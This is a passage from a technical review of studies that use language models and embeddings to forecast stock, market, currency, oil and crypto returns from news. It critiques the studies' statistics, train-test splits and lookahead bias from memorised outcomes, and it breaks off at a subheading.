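For news released during trading hours, GPT-4 had a higher Sharpe ratio (2.63) than the OpenAI embeddings (1.71) or MiniLM, a smaller embedding model (0.79). Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute the gap to a shortage of training examples, which the embedding models needed and GPT-4 did not. There were 26,109 company-days with such news, compared with 105,742 for overnight news.

The regressions had even less data than these totals, because Lopez-Lira and Tang refitted them every month on only the previous six months. For intraday news, that was roughly 5,000 examples, with 1,536 numbers in each OpenAI vector. A shortage of examples would explain why performance dropped from the overnight to the intraday sample, but it should hurt MiniLM less, because its vectors have only 384 numbers. MiniLM's Sharpe ratio fell more, by 44 percent, compared with 32 percent for the OpenAI embeddings.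 The standard error of the Sharpe ratio is also larger, at about 0.7, because there are only 526 trading days. The results are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that zero-shot models have an advantage when data is scarce.

RavenPack's commercial score did better than the Humana example suggests. Lopez-Lira and Tang included it and GPT-4's score in one regression, and both helped explain the initial reaction to overnight news. A RavenPack score of +0.65 was associated with a 0.74 percent higher initial reaction when GPT-4's answer was held fixed, so the vendor's score contained information that GPT-4's three labels did not capture. For the drift, the same RavenPack score was associated with a difference of less than 1 bp, while GPT-4's score remained clearly significant. GPT-4 may be better at interpreting difficult news, or RavenPack's customers may trade on its scores before the market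 opens, so that the opening price already reflects them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training on tone or on returns

FinBERT is at a disadvantage partly because it was trained on sentences that people had labelled by tone, whereas researchers tested it on price moves. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), written from a hedge fund's perspective, recommends labelling news by its probable effect on the price. A gloomy article that tells investors nothing new would then be labelled neutral. The review also points out that the same news can have opposite effects. Strong job figures may raise share prices when inflation is falling and lower them when investors fear higher interest rates.

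In Kirtac's results, Meta's LLaMA-3 was more accurate at classifying tone than at predicting returns. After training on the relevant labels, it correctly classified 84.2 percent of sentences that people had labelled by tone and 61.2 percent of public headlines paired with subsequent returns.

Training on returns removes this mismatch but creates new problems. Kirtac and Germano collected 965,375 news articles about single US companies from January 2010 to June 2023. They labelled an article 1 if the company's shares beat the market over the three days starting with the day of publication, and 0 otherwise. They used these labels to fine-tune BERT and OPT, an open model from Meta that resembles GPT-3. They left FinBERT and the Loughran-McDonald word list unchanged. Their portfolios held the fifth of shares with the highest scores and sold short the fifth with the lowest.

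Kirtac's follow-up study fine-tuned five networks, including FinBERT, on the same labels. It trained them on articles up to 2023 and tested them on 190,236 articles from June 2024 to January 2026.

| Classifier | Accuracy, first study | Sharpe ratio, first study | Accuracy, follow-up | Sharpe ratio, follow-up | Milliseconds per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | – | – | 78.7% | 2.85 | 112.0 |
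| OPT | 74.4% | 3.05 | 76.3% | 2.45 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) | – | – | 74.8% | 2.25 | 9.4 |
| BERT | 72.5% | 2.11 | 72.8% | 1.95 | 8.8 |
| FinBERT | 72.2% | 2.07 | 71.3% | 1.75 | 8.5 |
| Loughran-McDonald word list | 50.1% | 1.23 | 50.3% | 0.68 | 2.3 |

The first study deducts trading costs of 10 basis points per trade, and the second deducts 5. The second also uses a smaller version of OPT, with 1.3 billion parameters instead of 2.7 billion.

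The three-day return in the first study includes the whole day of publication, so a classifier gets credit for the initial reaction and for any price move earlier that day. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well it predicts drift. Including that day probably explains how FinBERT reached 72.2 percent accuracy without any training on returns.

The random choice of test articles is another weakness. Suppose an article about Norvale Pumps from Tuesday is in the training set and one from Wednesday is in the test set. Each label covers three days, and the two labels share two of them, so training on the first article gives a network some information about the second article's label. OPT and BERT could benefit from this, but FinBERT and the word list could not. The trading test, from August 2021 to July 2023, also covers months from which OPT and BERT had training articles. Kirtac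 and Germano report gains in that test of 355 percent for OPT, 235 percent for BERT, 165 percent for FinBERT and 0.91 percent for the word list.

Most of the articles in the first study also predate OPT's release in 2022. OPT's original training text may therefore have covered events that followed the articles, and more of them than the training text of BERT, which dates from 2018. The word list that Kirtac and Germano used is also from 2022, but it can't contain information about what happened to a company's shares.

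The follow-up study corrects the random split and the exposure to later text. Its test period starts after the release of every model it compares, and the ranking stays the same. Even with the same training on returns as the other networks, FinBERT still ranks last among them, slightly behind ordinary BERT. Extra training on financial text seems to add little once a network has hundreds of thousands of labelled articles to learn from.

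The size of Kirtac's results is harder to accept. The return data come from the CRSP database, whose daily returns run from one close to the next. For an article released at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Tuesday's return therefore includes the price jump at the open. The labels appear to use that full return, so much of the 78.7 percent accuracy may again reflect the initial reaction. The same concern applies to the portfolio returns. In Kirtac's replication with public data, LLaMA-3's accuracy fell to 61.2 percent and its Sharpe ratio to 0.92, which Kirtac attributes to less precise time stamps and company matching.

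Some of the figures also contradict each other, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them. Overall accuracy must lie between the share of rises and the share of falls that a classifier gets right, because it is a weighted average of the two. Yet Kirtac and Germano report that the word list got 51.3 percent of rises and 52.2 percent of falls right, but only 50.1 percent overall. The follow-up has the same problem. It also reports that the word-list portfolio earned an average of 0.08 percent a day after costs but lost 9 percent over the whole period. At the stated volatility, that average would have produced a gain of about 30 percent.

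Fine-tuning a language model on returns doesn't always improve its predictions. Guo and Hauptmann (2025), in *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations*, tested this at an asset manager in Geneva. They first predicted returns using vectors from an unchanged language model, and then trained the language model on returns as well. Fine-tuning improved the predictions in some markets but not in others.

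None of these tests directly compares GPT-4 with a small network trained on returns. Kirtac's two studies did not include GPT-4, and Lopez-Lira and Tang's did not include an encoder fine-tuned on returns. Zhang and Zhang cite work in which ChatGPT, given a well-designed prompt, beat FinBERT on headlines, but that FinBERT was trained on tone rather than returns. The closest available comparison is with the regression on OpenAI's embeddings, which was also trained on returns and did about as well as GPT-4 in the overnight results.

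The small models need less computing power, though even LLaMA-3 needs only a modest amount. At the speeds Kirtac reports, LLaMA-3 would process Lopez-Lira and Tang's 159,137 headlines in about five hours, FinBERT in 23 minutes and the word list in six minutes. LLaMA-3 needs 54 gigabytes of graphics memory, and FinBERT needs 4.4. LLaMA-3's tenth of a second per article makes no difference to someone who trades at the open on overnight news, but it could matter to someone who tries to trade before the price has moved.

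### News without its predictable part

Embedding regressions have another weakness, which Didisheim and colleagues set out to fix. Much of an article's content is predictable from the type of company it covers. Articles about technology companies mention software, and articles about heavily indebted companies mention credit ratings. A regression on the full embedding therefore partly learns to predict price changes from the type of company.

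The researchers used 6.7 million Reuters articles about single US stocks from 1996 to 2022. A language model called E5-Mistral-7B turned each article into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and they averaged the vectors for each company and month. Every month they ran a regression across companies:

E = Sβ + ε

Here E contains the vectors and S contains 132 characteristics of each company, such as its size, valuation, debt and past returns. Sβ is the part that the characteristics explain, and the researchers call the remainder, ε, "pure news". Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in Norvale's vector is 1.2 this month, and the regression predicts 0.3 for a company with Norvale's characteristics, so the remaining 0.9 is pure news. The characteristics explained only 7.7 percent of the variation in the vectors, or 10.2 percent with the company's industry added.

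They then calculated each share's portfolio weight from its vector, w = b₁x₁ + … + b_D x_D, and chose the coefficients that would have produced the highest Sharpe ratio in the data up to that month. They held the portfolio for the following month and repeated the procedure.

The Sharpe ratio was 1.1 with the raw embeddings. Subtracting the average vector each month, so that purchases and short sales balanced, raised it to 1.7. Removing everything that the 132 characteristics could predict raised it to 3.1. The best of 132 portfolios, each built on one characteristic, reached 1.4. These figures exclude trading costs.

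Removing the characteristics took out less than a tenth of the variation, but it made the portfolio much less volatile. As more of them were removed, the average return fell slightly, from 5.3 to 4.8 percent a year, while volatility fell by 70 percent, so the Sharpe ratio roughly tripled. The portfolio based on pure news earned about the same return as the one based on raw news, with far fewer side bets on groups of stocks that rise and fall together, such as cheap companies or recent winners.

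#### Large companies

The Sharpe ratio was 1.4 for companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange and 2.7 for smaller ones. Didisheim and colleagues argue that the ratio was lower for large companies because there were fewer of them, not because the market for their shares is more efficient. The large-company portfolio was chosen from an average of 832 companies a month. When the researchers drew 832 companies at random from the full sample, the ratio was 1.5.

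Another of their results weakens this argument. They also sorted companies into fifths by predicted return, a more conventional method. Buying the top fifth and selling the bottom fifth earned 12.8 percent a year with equal holdings, but 6.7 percent when larger companies received more weight (up to a cap). Volatility was similar in both cases. Poorer diversification would raise volatility without changing the average return, so the lower return suggests that the effect really is weaker in large companies, as Lopez-Lira and Tang found for daily drift.

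#### Slow reaction or lasting traits

The forecasts also cover a much longer period than GPT-4's. Chen, Kelly and Xiu found that prices absorbed most of the information in raw embeddings within a few days. Pure news lost about half of its predictive power after the first month but remained significant for up to 18 months. Didisheim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors react very slowly.

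Another possibility, which He raised for Llama-2 embeddings, is that news describes lasting traits of a business. The forecasts still worked after removing 132 characteristics, which account for the traits they measure. But pure news still contains much that persists. Adding the previous month's vectors to the regression raised the explained share from under 10 to about 35 percent, and also removing that part weakened the portfolio. This would happen if investors were still absorbing last month's news, or if the articles described traits missing from the 132 characteristics.

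In their North American test, Guo and Hauptmann found that adding news vectors to conventional company data improved a portfolio that only bought shares, but the long-short portfolio did worse than one that used the company data alone. They suspect that irrelevant news diluted the signal for shares with low returns.

#### When good news precedes a fall

Regressions on returns can also exploit overreaction, which a good-or-bad label can't. Didisheim and colleagues used a separate neural network to break the articles down into 5,000 topics and checked whether the price move in the month of the news continued in the next month. It tended to continue for 61 percent of topics, including earnings forecasts and criminal charges against companies. It tended to reverse for the rest, including large price swings during the day and government bailouts of banks. The topics that tended to reverse made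 up 38 percent of the weight in a version of the portfolio built on topics.

The researchers also looked for general rules. Negative words and numbers were associated with underreaction, which fits what Kargarzadeh and colleagues found for news containing numbers. Uncertain language and heavy coverage were associated with overreaction. The researchers measured negative and uncertain language with the Loughran-McDonald lists, so word counts remain useful for describing news even where they fail to forecast returns. But together the four features explained only 4 percent of the differences between topics. Past returns are much better than any simple rule about wording at identifying news that prices overreact to.

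#### Better reading or better memory

Mistral's training text includes events from the test period, so the Sharpe ratio of 3.1 could partly reflect memory. To check, the researchers repeated the test with point-in-time models, trained only on text from before each forecast, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same design whose training text ran to 2022. The Sharpe ratio was 1.63 for the point-in-time models and 1.61 for the other model. Didisheim and colleagues argue that memory matters less for embeddings than for written answers, because language models are trained to predict words, not returns.

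The comparison is good evidence that later text didn't help a model of this size. But both ratios are about half of 3.1, and the researchers attribute the difference to Mistral's greater size and more extensive training. Across models without a date limit, the ratio did rise steadily with size:

| Model | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2.1 |
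| E5-Mistral | 7 billion | 3.1 |
| Llama3 | 8 billion | 3.3 |
| Llama3 | 70 billion | 3.8 |
| Llama3 | 405 billion | 4.1 |

Larger models understand text better but also memorise more of it, so either could explain this pattern. Results from a small model that can't store many outcomes are weak evidence of how many a model with 405 billion parameters has stored.

One further test separates the effect of more training from the effect of memory. Kelly and colleagues retrained the point-in-time model on about 140 times as much text, still with nothing from after the forecast date. This raised the Sharpe ratio for 2014 to 2022 from 1.6 to 1.9. More training therefore improves the forecasts even when the model cannot remember later events, but the gain is small compared with the difference between the point-in-time models and Mistral.

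## Market-wide news, central banks, currencies and commodities

Researchers testing forecasts of individual shares can check them against hundreds of outcomes a day, and many of the errors cancel out. With forecasts of the whole market, they have only one outcome a day, and a single war or bank failure can decide the result for a month.

A standard approximation puts a number on the difference. If someone makes N independent forecasts a year, each with correlation c with the outcome, then

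Sharpe ratio ≈ c × √N

The stock forecasts in He's paper reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.97 with an average IC of only 0.027 because N, the number of forecasts a year, was large. One daily forecast of a single asset with the same correlation would give a Sharpe ratio of 0.027 × √252 = 0.43. A correlation that small would take about 22 years of daily data to differ from zero by two standard errors.

### Good and bad news on the front page

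In *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, Chen, Tang, Zhou and Zhu gave GPT-3.5 84,535 headlines and news alerts from the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, published between January 1996 and December 2022. They asked whether each one suggested that US share prices were going up or going down, with "unknown" as a third option. GPT-3.5 answered "unknown" for 70 percent. The researchers then calculated a ratio for each month:

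good-news ratio = headlines marked "going up" / all headlines

The bad-news ratio is defined the same way, but for "going down". An average month had 261 headlines, 46 of them good and 33 bad, which gives a good-news ratio of 0.18 and a bad-news ratio of 0.13.

When the good-news ratio was one standard deviation above its average, the S&P 500's return over the risk-free rate was 1.02 percentage points higher in the same month and 0.53 points higher in the next. The ratio explained 1.37 percent of the variation in next-month returns, a correlation of about 0.12. When the bad-news ratio was one standard deviation above its average, the return was 1.03 points lower in the same month, but the ratio had no relation to the next month's return.

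Some of the same-month relationship probably comes from headlines about price moves that had already happened, since words such as "bounce" and "notch" were common in the headlines marked good. The next-month result is more informative, and it remained when the researchers controlled for the current month's return.

The relationship lasted for about six months. The share of variation explained rose to 8.5 percent for returns over a full year, but this isn't stronger evidence, because the sample has only 27 separate years and the t-statistic fell from 2.22 at one month to 1.48 at twelve.

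The researchers attribute this to investors acting on bad news at once but discounting good news whose reliability they can't judge. The bad-news ratio explained 11 percent of the variation in subsequent GDP growth, compared with 1 percent for the good-news ratio. So GPT-3.5 seems to have identified bad news well, and share prices had already adjusted to it by the end of the month. The pattern is reversed for individual companies, where most of the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found followed bad news. This may be because a small company's shares are difficult to sell short, whereas anyone with a futures account can bet against the whole market.

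To imitate a real forecaster, the researchers fitted the regression to 1996–2005, forecast January 2006, then added one month of data at a time until the end of 2022. They compared the squared errors with those from simply forecasting the historical average return:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / historical average's squared errors)

The result was 1.17 percent for good news and −2.55 percent for bad news, so the bad-news forecasts were worse than the average. An investor who used the good-news forecasts to move money between shares and Treasury bills would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. Over 17 years, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.24, so the improvement could easily be luck. Much of the gain in accuracy came from two periods, 2008–2010 and 2021–2022.

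### Other models on the same headlines

The table shows the change in the market's return, in percentage points, when each ratio was one standard deviation higher. The t-statistics are for good news and the next month's return.

| Classifier | Good news, same month | Good news, next month | t-statistic | Bad news, same month | Bad news, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 2.22 | −1.03 | 0.05 |
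| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.38 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.56 | −1.08 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −1.37 | −0.21 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | −0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.10 |
| Loughran-McDonald word list | 0.24 | −0.23 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.17 |

The researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT appears to be the only model that can extract this information is too strong. The standard errors for good news and the next month are between 0.22 and 0.32, which is too large to distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 or BERT. Even the gap of 0.50 between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

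DeepSeek's labels matched the market's moves in the same month about as well as GPT-3.5's did, but they failed to predict the next month's moves. The researchers suggest this is because DeepSeek's training put more emphasis on Chinese. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3.5. They attribute GPT-4's weaker result to its tendency to label uncertain headlines as good or bad.

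BERT was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers fine-tuned it on only 300 hand-labelled headlines, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. The resulting model associated "plummet" with good news. Kirtac and Germano trained BERT on hundreds of thousands of articles, so its failure here, with so little training data, is weak evidence about small classifiers in general.

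### Could GPT-3.5 have remembered the market?

GPT-3.5's training text ran to September 2021, so it could have contained the outcomes for 309 of the 324 months. For example, a front-page headline from October 2008 is easy to date, and that month's crash is one of the most written-about market events. The researchers offer three checks.

They first compared GPT-3.5 with BERT, which dates from 2018. If later text had helped GPT-3.5, its lead should have grown between 2018 and 2021. It didn't, which is some evidence against an advantage from those three years. But the check can't detect memory of earlier events, which a larger model trained on more text can store in more detail. The researchers also plotted GPT-3.5's cumulative lead over BERT, which rose sharply in 2008 and then stayed flat. The flat line means that the two models did about equally well from then on, although the researchers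 read it as sustained outperformance. Nearly all of the lead therefore came from the 2008 crisis, when recall would have been most useful.

They also argue that GPT-4 should have done better than GPT-3.5 if memory mattered, because GPT-4's training text ran to April 2023. However, the later cutoff added only the last 15 months of the sample.

The most relevant check uses headlines from October 2021 to December 2023, all later than GPT-3.5's cutoff. The researchers forecast weekly returns from the previous four weeks' headlines, using the first 35 weeks to fit the regression. Over the remaining 80 or so weeks, the good-news ratio predicted returns better than the historical average did. They show this only in a graph, and 80 weeks are too few to establish a correlation of around 0.1. The monthly forecasts got worse in 2022, when the model could no longer have remembered outcomes. That would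 explain the timing better than the researchers' suggestion that investors had begun to use language models, since ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, though one bad year could also be chance.

### Central-bank statements

Central banks publish some of the most closely read texts in finance. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026), a text classification benchmark, labels a sentence hawkish if it supports higher interest rates or expresses concern about inflation, dovish if it supports lower rates or expresses concern about a weak economy, and neutral if it has no clear implication for policy.

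Hansen and Kazinnik's *Can ChatGPT Decipher Fedspeak?* (2024) tested GPT models on announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. "Fedspeak" is the Federal Reserve's technical language for its decisions. The GPT models came closer to human judgement than BERT or word lists did, according to Advisor Perspectives' *ChatGPT Can Decode Fed Speak, Predict Stock Moves From Headlines* (2023). Hansen and Kazinnik also found GPT-4's explanations of its labels comparable to human reasoning.

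This evidence shows how well models read central bank statements, which is different from predicting how prices will move. Suppose investors expect the Fed to raise rates by half a percentage point, and it raises them by a quarter point and warns about inflation. "Hawkish" is the correct label, but the rise is smaller than expected, so the yield on two-year Treasury bonds would probably fall and their price would rise. To predict that move, a model needs to know what investors expected, which isn't in the statement.

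The small number of Federal Reserve meetings limits any test of how the market responds to them. In *Does FOMC Tone Really Matter?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini labelled the statements from 72 meetings between 2011 and 2024 as hawkish (29), dovish (25) or neutral (18). With 54 hawkish or dovish statements, a forecaster would have to be right about 63 percent of the time to show convincingly that it did better than chance. The model also labelled the December 2015 statement hawkish, although investors widely expected that meeting's rate rise.

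*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) has a larger sample and tests how the market responds. It uses an index based on an AI reading of the Fed's minutes, which come out three weeks after each meeting, for 167 meetings from 2005 to 2025. The researchers predicted before seeing the results that a positive surprise in the index would raise the two-year yield on the day of release. A surprise of one standard deviation moved the yield by less than one basis point. Ten-year yields and expected inflation showed no clear response either. The researchers conclude that the market doesn't price the information in the index. Another possibility is that investors had already learned it from speeches and data in the three weeks before the release.

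Language models may be better at predicting the size of a market reaction than its direction. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders with different biases and attitudes to risk. Each read the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference and forecast interest rates in the swap market, where prices reflect the expected path of the central bank's rate. Collodel compared the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts, averaged over ten runs, with the gap between the highest and lowest swap rates the next day. The rank correlation was 0.53 for two-year swaps.

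The sample has 293 conferences from 1998 to March 2026, although the swap data start only in 2005. Collodel reports that the result holds for conferences from January 2025 onward, which were not in Gemini's training data. The ECB holds eight conferences a year, so that period includes only about ten, and a rank correlation based on ten observations has to exceed roughly 0.65 to be significant. The full-sample result is useful to a central bank that wants to know whether a draft will unsettle markets, but a bond trader could not use it to decide whether to buy or sell.

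### Currencies

With several currencies, a researcher can rank them against each other as in a stock test, but the ranking is short. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, used ten major currencies and 174,820 releases of economic data from January 1996 to October 2024. GPT-4o received numbers instead of headlines. For example, Australia's trade surplus was 4.5 billion dollars when forecasters had expected 6.1 billion, and GPT-4o answered that the Australian dollar would weaken. The prompt named the currency but gave no date. A currency's score was

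(strengthen answers − weaken answers) / all answers

over the previous 1 to 60 months. Each month, Izadyar bought the two currencies with the highest scores and sold short the two with the lowest. The Sharpe ratio exceeded 0.7 for the best periods, and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results. With a 48-month score, about a quarter of the return came from known currency strategies, such as buying currencies with high interest rates.

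The scores worked best when they covered three to five years of releases. One month's news barely changes a four-year score, so the strategy seems to favour countries whose economies stay strong for years. Its success is therefore weak evidence that exchange rates react slowly to individual releases. As in the front-page study, most of the predictive power came from good news. Izadyar found that bad news moved exchange rates more at first, which leaves less drift afterwards.

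Only the last 12 months of this sample follow GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, but memory is less of a concern than with headlines because an undated trade balance is hard to recognise. When Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each release, on average under 6 percent of its guesses for a given year were correct. The returns of a portfolio built from GPT-4o's direct recollections of monthly currency moves were also unrelated to the strategy's. GPT-4o's scores did not diverge from GPT-3.5's after the older model's cutoff, but this check did not compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

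In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label 927 articles about the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada as hawkish, dovish, neutral or mixed. Machine-learning models combined these labels with past exchange rates, oil prices and other data to forecast whether the US dollar would rise against the Canadian dollar. The period tested, June 2024 to June 2026, is entirely after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff.

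The best models were right 63 to 67 percent of the time, but the result has a serious flaw. The currency market closes for about 48 hours each weekend, and the researchers filled those hours with the last available price. They counted an unchanged price as "not up", so a model could be right simply by recognising that the market was closed. The last column shows the estimated accuracy of a rule that answers "not up" when the weekend leaves the price unchanged and "up" otherwise.

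| Forecast horizon | Best model | Always the more common answer | Weekend rule (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66.1% | 63.1% | 65% |
| 3 hours | 65.1% | 61.5% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 66.6% | 57.8% | 66% |
| 24 hours | 63.2% | 51.1% | 65% |

The weekend rule, which ignores the news, does about as well as the models, and nobody can trade on it. The researchers' tests also suggest that the news contributed little. Removing GPT-4o-mini's sentiment labels changed accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points. When the models forecast the exchange rate itself one hour ahead, their typical error was more than eight times that of a forecast of no change.

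### Oil

Good and bad news are harder to define for a commodity. An attack on a pipeline is bad news for the energy industry, but it usually raises the price of oil. In *Beyond Polarity*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to score how bullish each article was for crude oil, but they asked the model for the sentiment "toward energy markets", so it could score such an attack as negative when it should be positive. This may be one reason their forecasts depended more on the strength of the sentiment and the uncertainty in the articles than on whether the news was positive.

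One study used GPT-4o, a small Llama model and FinBERT to score 8,639 energy articles from 2020 to 2025, then predicted from the weekly average scores whether US crude oil futures would rise the following week. Prices rose in 53 percent of weeks. Accuracy was 54 percent with GPT-4o's scores, 56 percent with GPT-4o and FinBERT combined, and 58 percent with GPT-4o and Llama combined. Over about 255 test weeks, GPT-4o's scores led to 137 correct forecasts, compared with about 135 from always predicting a rise.

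The best of the six combinations they tried was only about 1.6 standard errors better than that. Dai and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.25 between GPT-4o's forecasts and the next week's returns. That is high, but they seem to have tuned the forecasting model on the same weeks they used to evaluate it. Most of the sample also came before GPT-4o's cutoff, and they don't report separate results for the period after it.

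### Crypto-assets

The evidence is most limited for crypto-assets, where many studies measure how well models agree with human labels. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which a fine-tuned GPT-4 classified the sentiment of crypto news with about 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 84.3 percent for FinBERT. These figures don't measure whether prices moved in the predicted direction.

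*Bitcoin's Edge* (2025) tests whether the sentiment of messages embedded in blockchain transactions, rather than news, predicts prices. Sentiment alone predicted Bitcoin's next-day direction 6.25 percent better than random guessing but failed to beat the baselines for Ethereum. Simple rule-based scoring worked better than transformers. In *CryptoPulse* (2025), GPT-3.5 labelled news by a majority vote of three imagined traders. The researchers found the labels too noisy to use directly, so they used them only to limit the size of the price changes that another model forecast.

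According to the review *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026), most predictors of Bitcoin's price fail on new data or earn no trading profit even when they are statistically significant. In one study of more than 500 crypto-assets, ordinary linear regression forecast returns better than neural networks did.

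## How remembered outcomes inflate backtests, and how to detect it

GPT-3.5's labels for front pages from 2008 may reflect training data about how the stock market moved that year. The same problem could affect any test on news from before a model's training cutoff. Even slight memorization of outcomes is enough to distort such a test, because the predictable part of a return is tiny compared with the unpredictable part.

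### A forecast with a remembered part

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* splits the return r that follows a headline into two parts:

r = μ + ε

Here μ is the return that a perfect reader would expect from the headline, and ε is the surprise, which nobody could have known at the time. Without memory of later events, a model can at best forecast μ. If its training text covered the days after the headline, its forecast f may be

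f = μ + γLε

L measures how much of the outcome the model has stored, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). γ, also from 0 to 1, measures how much of the stored outcome gets into the forecast when the model is prompted about the headline. A model can have a high L and a γ of zero, in which case it gives the outcome when asked for it directly, but the stored outcome doesn't affect its forecast from the headline.

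A backtest checks whether forecasts and returns move together. If μ and ε are uncorrelated and L is the same for every headline, their covariance is

Cov(f, r) = Var(μ) + γL × Var(ε)

The first term comes from reading the news and the second from recalling the outcome. For news after the training cutoff, L is zero, so only the first term remains.

Suppose the predictable part of daily returns has a standard deviation of 0.1 percent and the surprise has a standard deviation of 2 percent. A perfect reader's forecasts then have a correlation of 0.05 with returns. If a model reads the news perfectly and also recalls half a percent of every surprise (γL = 0.005), its forecasts have a correlation of 0.15, three times the perfect reader's.

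Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020, it announced a 765-million-dollar loan from a US government agency to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day, its shares rose about 318 percent. The researchers later gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a careful reader would have expected the loan to raise the shares 5 percent, then μ is 5 and ε is the remaining 313. A model with γL = 0.005 would forecast a gain of 6.6 percent, and one with γL = 1 would forecast the full 318.

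Most studies ask only for a label, however, and "good" is the obvious label for this news with or without memory, because the headline in the researchers' example, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", already reports a price rise. The example is strong evidence that Llama had stored the outcome, but it doesn't show that this changed its answer. Recall affects a backtest when it turns "neutral" into "good" for a headline that sounds unimportant. Even one such change can raise a portfolio's return considerably. GPT-4's portfolio in Lopez-Lira and Tang's test bought 69 stocks on an average day, and in an equally weighted portfolio of that size, one stock that rises 318 percent adds 4.6 percentage points to the day's return.

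The formula assumes that whatever the model recalls is correct. False memories add noise and make a model look worse, and general knowledge about a company can distract a model from the headline. Knowledge of later events can also affect a forecast, even if the model has not memorized any prices. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give the example of a 2007 article about housing that a reader at the time might have called optimistic, but that a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may call negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting a company's name or a reported profit passes this test, but judging sentiment or listing risks does not.

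### What models can recall

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorized outcomes is to ask it for them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for prices and economic figures since 1990, giving only the name of the series and the date. They also showed it sets of about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

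| What GPT-4o had to recall | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, direction since the previous day | 81% correct | 46% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Month and year of the front-page headlines | 90% correct | 21% correct |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies, direction since the previous month | 80% correct (2014–2023) | 46% correct |
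| Month-end share price, smallest fifth, direction since the previous month | 49% correct (2014–2023) | 30% correct |

Scores can fall below 50 percent because a guess far from the true price always points the same way, whatever happened that month.

The average error for the S&P 500 is weak evidence that the model remembers outcomes, since the index moves by roughly that much on an ordinary day. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values, its error was 0.50 percent before the cutoff and 0.64 percent after it, so the error hardly depended on memory. The direction of the move is better evidence, because GPT-4o, given the same two values, got it right on 81 percent of days before the cutoff and 54 percent after.

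GPT-4o's recall was much better for companies that people write about often, and no better than chance for the smallest fifth of companies. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain accurate forecasts of small companies' returns, where Lopez-Lira and Tang found most of the drift. It is a more plausible explanation for large companies.

Results vary widely among large companies. GPT-4o got the direction right in 99 percent of months for Meta but only 73 percent for Apple, and its average price error was 0.4 percent for Meta and 36 percent for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the difference to Apple's longer price history. Share splits are a likelier reason for the price errors, since Meta had no splits in this period. Websites usually adjust old prices for later splits, but the researchers seem to have used prices as originally quoted. If so, the test understates what GPT-4o has memorized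 about Apple.

Another of their results can't be evidence of recall. When they supplied a company's two previous month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction right 74 to 76 percent of the time in every size group before the cutoff, and 72 to 76 percent of the time after it. No investor predicts monthly moves that well, so the measure is probably flawed.

#### Memory in embeddings

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also looked for remembered values in embeddings. They embedded sentences that named an economic indicator and a date but stopped before the figure, then fitted a regression to predict the true values from the embeddings, using the previous five years of data. The regression's forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with the next month's unemployment rate, compared with 0.39 for a five-year moving average.

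This is weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors of the date alone, with no mention of unemployment, did almost as well (0.92). If neighbouring dates have similar vectors, the regression can carry recent values forward, which works for a rate that changes slowly. The regression failed for GDP growth, which varies much more from one quarter to the next. The result is compatible with Didisheim and colleagues' view that memory matters less for embeddings than for written answers.

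#### Covid-19 in 2019

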